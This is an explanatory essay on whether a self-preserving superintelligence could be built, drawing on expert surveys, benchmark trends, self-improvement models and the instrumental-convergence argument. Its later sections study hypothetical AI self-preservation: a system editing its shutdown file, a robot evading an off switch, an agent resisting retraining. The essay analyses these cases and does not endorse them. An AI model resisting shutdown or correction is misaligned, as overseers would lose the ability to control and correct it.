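# Can a superintelligent AI that seeks self-preservation be built? The arguments, the experiments and the expert surveys

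## What the question asks

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform people at almost every kind of thinking. A machine seeks self-preservation when it acts to avoid shutdown, replacement or alteration. No superintelligence exists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of expert opinion, quotes the field's founding conjecture of 1955, that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. It adds that a machine of roughly human ability might create a more able one, which might create a more able one still. If the resulting machine sought self-preservation, people might not be able to switch it off or correct it.

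### Two claims

Whether anyone can build a superintelligence that seeks self-preservation depends on whether people can build a superintelligence at all and whether it would act to keep itself running. These two questions need separate evidence, because the first concerns what a system can do and the second concerns what it tends to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing machines with people on ten mental faculties, makes the same distinction. It measures capabilities and leaves "propensities", such as a system's willingness to take risks, for separate study.

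The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. If he is right, a machine's intelligence alone does not show whether it values its own survival.

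The thesis also makes one reading of the question too easy. If superintelligence is possible and can be combined with almost any goal, then somebody could in principle build one whose goal is to survive, although Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. The disputed claim is that self-preservation would turn up even in systems whose makers never asked for it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist when its operators correct it or shut it down. The stronger form of the disputed claim is that a superintelligence would not be corrigible unless somebody found a way to make it so.

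The probability that people build a superintelligence that preserves itself is the probability that they build one multiplied by the probability that it would preserve itself if built. Someone who puts the first at 60% and the second at 50% should put the combined probability at 30%. Because the second probability is conditional, a person who doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive can still be confident about how it would behave.

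The ability to survive is different from both intelligence and trying to survive. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists superintelligence separately from "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A fairly stupid program might be very good at staying in operation, as some computer viruses are, and a much more intelligent one might try to survive and fail.

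### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI about as capable as a skilled human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg, one of their co-authors, coined it independently in 2001. Research groups define it more precisely in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require an AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

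Surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two senses. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts, a group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, uses a much stricter definition, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched a typical accountant, nurse and teacher, but cost ten times their pay, could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and would fail the stricter one. The shared name causes mistakes. For example, Sarma and colleagues give the stricter definition in their summary, then attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to AI Impacts results in a later chapter. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour,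 the point at which machines could do any occupation, rather than any task, better and more cheaply than people.

Superintelligence is a level above all of these. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the standard definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An earlier definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared it with the best human brains, and named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. It also excluded companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can do, but they are not intellects, and they perform much worse than one brain in many fields, such as holding a conversation in real time.

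The 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals. The EA Forum, a discussion site with its own reference entries, describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. The requirement to outstrip every current system excludes today's companies, but a million well-organised copies of a human-level program might meet it. Enough speed or enough copies might therefore produce a superintelligence even if no machine could ever have a thought beyond human reach.

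Whether a system counts as AGI can depend heavily on the definition, as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows. Hendrycks and colleagues scored it on ten abilities adapted from human psychological tests, each worth ten points. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, well short of AGI. Aguilera Briones tested the opposite claim, that systems of that generation were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim passed under the definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychological-test definition, one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. He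 chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the particular verdicts deserve little weight, but it is useful to know that they disagree.

Those levels also help clarify what counts as superintelligence, because they separate how well a system performs from how widely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) ranks general systems from the 50th percentile of skilled adults, through the 90th and 99th, to a level that exceeds all humans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". However well it plays, it isn't a superintelligence, because its skill is limited to one game and doesn't extend to virtually all domains.

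### Four senses of "achievable"

People who call superintelligence achievable may mean that the laws of physics permit it, or that enough further work on present methods, chiefly large neural networks trained on very large amounts of data, would produce it. Others may mean that it will probably exist by some date, such as 2050, or that people will probably build it eventually, by whatever method.

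Physical possibility is the weakest of these because it follows from each of the others without implying any of them. Bostrom made this point about computer hardware in 1998, writing that a study of what is physically feasible shows, at best, what will happen if people want it to, but not when.

It is therefore consistent to believe that physics allows such an AI and that present methods cannot produce it. An engineer in 1800 could have concluded from watching birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and also, correctly, that no steam engine of the day could power it. Some AI experts have held a similar position. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 32.5% of respondents ticked methods "currently completely unknown". Respondents could tick several boxes, so some of them may also have expected known methods to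 contribute. But anyone who ticked only that box and then named a year for HLMI was, in effect, saying that it was possible but that the methods of 2012 and 2013 would not produce it.

Even if present methods are good enough to build the machine, it might never appear, because governments might forbid it or the money might run out. Sarma and colleagues list regulation, public backlash, tighter credit and shortages of computing power among the possible causes of another long slump in AI research.

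Survey questions usually concern dates, and their exact wording determines which sense an answer addresses. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the forecasts leave out the risk of war or collapse. Respondents could also answer "never". Of 170 respondents, 28 did so when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, but only two did when asked for the year by which it would be 10% likely. Most of the 28 were evidently unwilling to give HLMI a 90% chance by any year, which is very different from calling it impossible.

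Sarma and colleagues also distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use and from its effects on society. The two claims here require only first existence, so a superintelligence that never left the laboratory would count.

### Where self-preservation could come from

Suppose an operator sets an AI system to run a long calculation, and the system edits the file that would have switched it off at midnight. The edit could have at least four explanations.

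Survival might be one of the system's final goals. Bostrom observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with human-like motives often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, and that designers could leave this motive out of an artificial agent. They might also include it unintentionally, for example by making a digital copy of a human brain that inherits the fear of death.

Survival might instead be an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another. Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal concerning the future can often do more for that goal by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis extends this to agents with very different final goals, and needs a separate argument.

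The edit could also be a habit. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots who do not want to die. A model might continue the pattern whenever its situation resembles one of those stories. Later training can also add habits, since developers who reward a model for finishing tasks may unintentionally reward it for avoiding interruption.

The edit might also be a by-product of obedience. If the operator wrote "finish the calculation whatever happens", the system treated the shutdown file as an obstacle, like a full disk, and edited it to keep working. This differs subtly from having survival as an instrumental goal. An agent with that goal works out that it must keep running in order to finish, but a system that is only following the instruction need not represent its own survival at all.

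The midnight edit fits all four explanations, so observing it once cannot decide between them, but changing the conditions might. A system with survival as a final goal should resist even after the calculation is done. A system with survival only as an instrumental goal should lose its reason to resist if an equally good system is ready to take over. A habit should appear or disappear depending on how the scene is worded, and a by-product should disappear once the operator says clearly that shutdown takes priority. These predictions are rough, and real systems may mix the four, but the predictions matter because each explanation calls for a different remedy. Rewriting an instruction is easy, for example, but it would not change a final goal.

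### What there is to preserve

A person's survival is one thing, but an AI system has three things that could be preserved or lost separately: the running process, the weights and the goals. A language model in use is a process running on a computer, and shutting it down is like closing a program. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training, stored in files from which an operator can start any number of identical processes. Replacing the model threatens the use of its weights. Further training can change the system's goals, if it has any, while the product keeps its name and goes on answering questions.

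Bostrom argues that an advanced agent's goals would matter most to it. Software can move between machines and duplicate itself exactly, so the agent need not care what happens to any one copy. But if its final goals are replaced, it will stop working towards them, which is as bad for those goals as its destruction. Such an agent might let its operators shut down one copy if another continued with the same goals, yet resist retraining that left every copy running. A test that checked only whether the agent resisted shutdown would wrongly classify it as corrigible.

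None of this requires consciousness. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the system has subjective experiences, and the explanations of the midnight edit concern what a system does and what causes it. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote two early papers on the subject, called tendencies such as self-preservation "basic drives". Bostrom objects that the word "drive" suggests an inner tug of the kind that people feel. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

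### Four kinds of evidence

Philosophical and technical arguments can show that a claim involves no contradiction, or that it follows from premises people already accept. They are the natural evidence for whether something is physically possible, but weak evidence for when it will happen. Mathematical models support narrower conclusions with more certainty. A proof can establish that any agent meeting certain conditions will avoid shutdown, but not whether anyone will build such an agent.

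Tests on language models and records of incidents cover only existing systems. One well-documented case is enough to show that an AI system can act against its own shutdown, but the case alone does not identify the cause. Extending the finding to a superintelligence requires a separate argument.

Surveys measure what experts believe. They can show how common a view is among the people who know the technology best, and how much those people disagree. Müller and Bostrom warned that their own method is limited because predictions about AI have often been inaccurate and tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when the question is asked. Sarma and colleagues add that no expert has a track record on this particular forecast, because the event has never happened, so no one can yet check whose probabilities deserve trust.

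## Arguments and measurements on whether superintelligence can be built

### From brains to superintelligence

Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible. This does not show that people can build a superintelligence, because intelligence far above the human level might be physically impossible, and even if it is possible, human engineers might be unable to build it.

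In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good predicted that the first "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also predicted that such machines would design all the later ones. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. Because people would have designed the first such machine, it could design one better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

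Good's argument started from an ultraintelligent machine that already existed. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010), argues that such a machine will be reached in steps and sets out what each step assumes. Chalmers distinguishes AI that is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ that is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, his term for superintelligence, that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step is conditional on "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, ban or loss of interest stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. The condition and the long timescales make the argument mostly about what people are able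 to do.

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI will arrive. The first relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour. If the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, and if people will one day be able to emulate it, then they will be able to make something that behaves as intelligently as a person. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

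The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks because, as Chalmers concedes, evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck to produce intelligence. People cannot tell how much from their own existence, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question. But this only affects how long a search from scratch might take, because an engineer who emulates a brain already has a working example to copy.

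Getting from AI to AI+ depends on whether people produce AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since people can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible on its own either, because improving an emulation only makes it a more accurate copy. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Humans are unlikely to be at the upper limit of possible intelligence already, because their skulls have to fit through a birth canal and their brains have to run on food, and neither limit applies to a data centre.

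The last step, from AI+ to AI++, relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Good's reasoning supports an improvement at every step but doesn't establish its size, which determines whether the machines ever reach AI++.

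The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It also does not have to be about "intelligence", which may not be a single measurable thing. Chalmers restates the argument with two abilities. The first, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, because better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. The second is an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which has to rise along with the first. If the two are poorly correlated, programming ability could explode while most other abilities stay roughly where they were. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and sixteen years later economists have included much the same possibility in their models of AI research.

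Running a mind faster is another possible route to superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis. An emulated brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, but enough fast copies of such a brain might meet Bostrom's definition without an intelligence explosion. Building them would be very difficult engineering, but known physics doesn't rule it out.

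### Whether a mind could be beyond any machine

Some critics reject the argument's starting premise that the brain is a machine of the relevant kind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued against it in 1961 using a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic and write a true statement that the system cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a person can see the statement is true, and concluded that no machine is equal to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a related argument.

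A common answer to Lucas is that a person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a human mind. Chalmers gives a different answer, which holds even if the critics are right about computation. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them. The same reply applies to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules, because an artificial system need not follow them either. Penrose and Dreyfus therefore deny only that a certain method will work. Lucas's conclusion, taken literally, is that no machine could match a person, but the human advantage might be confined to recognising that some unusual sentences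 of arithmetic are true. A machine could lack that advantage and still far exceed people in virtually all domains.

John Searle and Ned Block object that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That is reasonable here because superintelligence does not require consciousness.

The objection that would make human-level AI impossible is that something nonphysical contributes to human thought and nobody can reproduce it. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman defends a view of this kind in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He holds that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality when it does mathematics. He compares the brain to a radio, in which damage to the circuits can stop the music even though the music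 comes from somewhere else.

Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for the much stronger claim that nonphysical processes affect the brain in ways no machine could imitate. He does not consider the matter entirely settled. The radio comparison predicts that a complete account of a person's brain and surroundings would leave some of their behaviour unexplained. Nobody can check this yet, because neuroscientists are nowhere near a complete account. But they have not so far needed to look outside the brain for the source of a person's behaviour, and it seems fair to put a low probability on this objection.

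### Whether present methods can get there

Klainerman also makes an argument that does not depend on his view of the mind. He says that current AI systems get better at objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word, reducing an error or earning a reward, but great discoveries change the framework in which people state their objectives. He asks what objective a machine could have optimised to discover calculus, or to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He adds that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the mental work that produced the ideas.

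Evolution poses a problem for this argument. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors reproduce, which has no obvious connection with calculus, yet it produced people who invented calculus. A simple objective can therefore give rise to minds that form new concepts. But this doesn't show that predicting text, or earning rewards on programming tasks, can do the same. Evolution also worked on whole animals in a physical world over an immense period. The argument gives a reason to doubt one method and doesn't rule out others.

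Self-improvement is a further difficulty, which Klainerman compares to making a living cell. After seventy years of trying, chemists have made many of a cell's components but cannot make a whole cell from ordinary chemicals, partly because reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are present. AI has had similar partial successes. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that modifies its own coding software and tests the changes, can improve its ability to make further changes. AlphaEvolve has proposed improvements to algorithms that help train the language model it runs on. Klainerman thinks none of these comes close to a process that keeps improving itself without human help, and he expects people to make the major advances for the foreseeable future.

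The comparison with biology shows that working parts may be a long way from a working whole. It does not suggest that the whole is impossible, because living cells exist. Klainerman replies that a machine that forever improves its own capacity for improvement has no known counterpart in nature. This is true, but superintelligence does not require such a machine. Human researchers could reach it more slowly by continuing to make the important discoveries themselves.

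The history of AI is also a reason for caution about any particular method. Chalmers observed in 2010 that pioneers of one approach after another had made optimistic predictions that failed, although many had not seemed unreasonable at the time. He thought then that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

### Diminishing returns

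The most detailed case against an intelligence explosion, Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), grants nearly all of the preceding points. Thorstad mentions several critics, including Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who doubt that machines will acquire meaningful general intelligence. He takes their concerns seriously but accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. His arguments put the burden of proof on the people who predict this, and he says explicitly that they do not show it to be physically impossible.

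The required growth is extreme. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. People have wrongly extrapolated growth of this shape before. World population rose so steeply for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

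Thorstad expects machine intelligence to level off partly because researchers find the easiest ideas first, which makes further good ideas harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. He argues that using machines as researchers would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

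Another of his reasons is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster. An AI might write code in seconds and then wait months for a chip factory. Physics also limits chips, because the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes the circuits harder to cool.

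Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, researchers applied exponentially more computation over the years and got only linear improvements. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

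This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are novices or champions. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo, but each gain makes it a ten-to-one favourite over its previous version. Chalmers had pointed out that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. So whether a graph of progress is straight or bends upwards does not show how large the practical effects are.

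Thorstad is more persuasive about the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports it mainly with the remark that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. One case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot support a claim about dozens of generations of machines. The case also concerns Turing's ability as a designer, and some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer.

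But his evidence does not count against superintelligence. Moore's law continued for more than four decades, even as research productivity fell eighteen-fold, because companies kept adding people and money. With diminishing returns, each advance takes more effort, and whether progress stops depends on whether effort can grow fast enough. Thorstad also concedes that falling productivity may not be a great threat to research that goes only modestly beyond current knowledge. He is thinking of machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Bostrom's definition requires much less, and several more decades of ordinary, expensive progress might produce a machine that meets it.

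### What the scores show

A more modest objection is that AI progress will soon level off or already has. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on this index than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The paper also reports that the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation across many orders of magnitude, and estimates that ten times as much computation adds about 15 points.

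Cunningham and colleagues report no sign of a plateau, which would appear as a bend in that line, though they warn that figures for the computation behind models since 2024 are uncertain. Each additional point requires about 17% more computation or an equivalent improvement in algorithms. They cite estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. At those rates, computation would add 9 or 10 points a year and algorithms about 7. If companies ran out of money, chips or electricity to expand, more than half of the annual gain could disappear without any change in what is ultimately possible.

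Another common measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It tracks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems in AI research when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but seldom succeed at complex debugging. A single number for "AI ability" averages over such differences between tasks.

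Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, often saturate within two years of release. Once several systems score close to full marks, the test can no longer distinguish a plateau from rapid improvement. They add that researchers have found test questions in the training data of many systems, which inflates scores. A flat or rising score is therefore weak evidence about AI progress unless someone has checked the test for both problems.

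Mathematics has fewer of these problems, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a question nobody has solved. According to Klainerman, OpenAI announced in September 2026 an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together. In October the company released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts. Klainerman says that many of the claimed results are correct, while others still need checking.

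Klainerman denies that this shows machines can do what the best mathematicians do. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks AI has so far shown that it can produce results like Abel's, but not yet that it can produce theories like Galois's. This standard is much higher than the one sceptics applied a few years ago, and almost no human meets it. It is still fair for superintelligence, which has to exceed the best people at conceptual work as well as at proofs.

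Rising test scores are evidence that superintelligence can be built. If something about machines or about intelligence imposed a limit near the human level, progress should slow as systems approached it, but in several domains systems have gone straight past it. Each such case makes a general limit less likely. It does not rule one out, because tests favour tasks that people can set and mark. Superintelligence would have to exceed human ability in virtually all domains of interest, including some that are very hard to test, such as wisdom or skill at running a country for thirty years. There might be a limit in those domains that current tests would not detect.

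Forecasts that extrapolate from such measurements have moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, within three months, one of the group's forecasters moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's next report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates slightly earlier again. The group's original model calculated the date from METR's time horizons, so these forecasts are not fully independent of the benchmark evidence. An Automated Coder would also fall far short of superintelligence.

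### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Good's feedback loop is no longer purely hypothetical, because AI companies now use their own models for research. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI had made them slower. They also report that Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

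Even a real speed-up might not feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems keep increasing the rate of progress although the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. They express the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Their condition is

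return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

Suppose that researchers improve their algorithms by 1%. The last term gives the resulting increase in AI capability, the middle term gives the extra research effort that this capability supplies, and the first term gives the further improvement in algorithms from that effort. If that further improvement exceeds 1%, each round is larger than the one before. If it is less than 1%, the rounds shrink, as in the example of the halving gains, and progress driven by the loop alone slows to a stop. The first term already includes diminishing returns, so the dispute between Chalmers and Thorstad becomes a question about the size of three numbers.

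Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, measuring capability as the exponential of the ECI. The middle term must then exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% a point by spreading Anthropic's fourfold speed-up over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold over the same 16 points.

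They call this a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold estimate comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Replacing the fourfold estimate with the METR survey's gains of 1.4 to 2 times would lower the result to between 2% and 4% a point. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below their calculated 9%. The conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the tenfold estimate would reverse it.

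The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers now find the models much more useful.

Other evidence suggests that the loop might weaken as it runs. Many algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs. If this is generally true, an automated researcher with a fixed supply of chips would eventually produce ideas that it lacked the computing power to use. Some components of training are also close to their limits. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, however intelligent the programmer. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which AI improves quickly until the work it can't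 help with holds back further progress.

They also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research for progress to accelerate. This is the correlation obstacle again, and it is probably the most serious problem for anyone who expects AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence. Results in programming and mathematics are easy to check, so AI systems can practise these tasks millions of times. Diplomacy and medicine give slower and less certain feedback. An acceleration could therefore produce a system that was superhuman at writing software and proving theorems but ordinary at much else. Such a system might, however, discover better ways of learning that carried over to other fields.

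More capable AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic effects add to the research loop, so the two together can exceed the threshold even when the research loop alone does not. This growth is slower because companies have to build factories and power stations. It can also meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

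The current speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether that progress has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another mathematical model of the same loop, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In this model, progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, for example because a company has very productive researchers. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone sees progress speed up, and can end later as research becomes harder. When organisations share their improvements, progress across the whole field can become self-amplifying even if progress within each company has not, so measurements from inside one laboratory could miss it.

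A weak feedback loop would not make superintelligence impossible. The ECI rose 16 points during a period when, on the best available estimate, AI research could not sustain its own acceleration. Most of that rise came from people, money and chips, which could continue to drive progress for as long as the supply lasts.

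## Arguments about whether an advanced AI would preserve itself

### The argument in five premises

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes self-preservation as perhaps the most obvious case of a goal that helps with almost any other. It cites an example from a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee cannot do so if somebody has switched it off.

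The idea is older than the coffee robot. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, even if their goals seemed harmless. His own example was a chess robot, which plays no chess while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he remarks that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining the logic to his friends. Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Written out in full, it has five premises:

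1. The system has a goal that concerns the future.
2. The system is more likely to achieve that goal if it stays on.
3. The system knows this.
4. The system can do something to stay on.
5. Nothing else the system cares about outweighs its reason to stay on.

If all five are true of a system and it acts on its strongest reasons, it will try to stay on. Suppose a security guard reaches for the coffee robot's off switch while it is on its way to a café. The robot has a delivery to make and can't make it while it is off. It recognises what the guard is doing, can roll out of reach, and cares about nothing except the coffee, so it rolls away.

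Greater intelligence makes some of these premises more likely to be true. Bostrom notes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help its goals, and it would presumably find more ways to avoid shutdown. But his orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. If so, a superintelligence need not have a goal that its survival would serve, and even if it did, it might care more about something else. The argument is therefore stronger about a superintelligence's abilities than about its goals.

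### Cases where the reason disappears

Some goals give a system no lasting reason to stay on, except perhaps to check that it has achieved them. If the operator tells the coffee robot to deliver one cup and then switch itself off, the robot has a reason to avoid the guard on the way to the café, but not after it has delivered the cup. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it might keep checking, and keep acquiring resources for further checks, as long as nothing else serves its goal better. The coffee robot could likewise stay on to check the cup again. It will stop only if it treats a very high probability of success as good enough, or if further checking would work against its goal, for example because the goal requires it to switch off within a minute.

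A system whose goal covers only its next step has even less reason to protect itself. A language model that tried only to predict the next word would achieve its goal as soon as it produced the word, so a shutdown a minute later would not affect that goal. A system might also have no goals at all. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that plenty of existing technology performs tasks without having goals, and asks why intelligent technology should be different. Tarsney agrees that a very capable AI might not have to be an agent, but he expects people to build agents anyway. A language model becomes much more of an agent when someone embeds it in software that takes an objective, makes a plan and carries it out, and such systems can replace human workers.

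An agent with a short task may not protect itself, because doing so would take too long. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to develop new technology or hoard resources, because either would delay the delivery. Similarly, a robot fetching coffee has no reason to stop and guard its off switch if nobody is near the switch.

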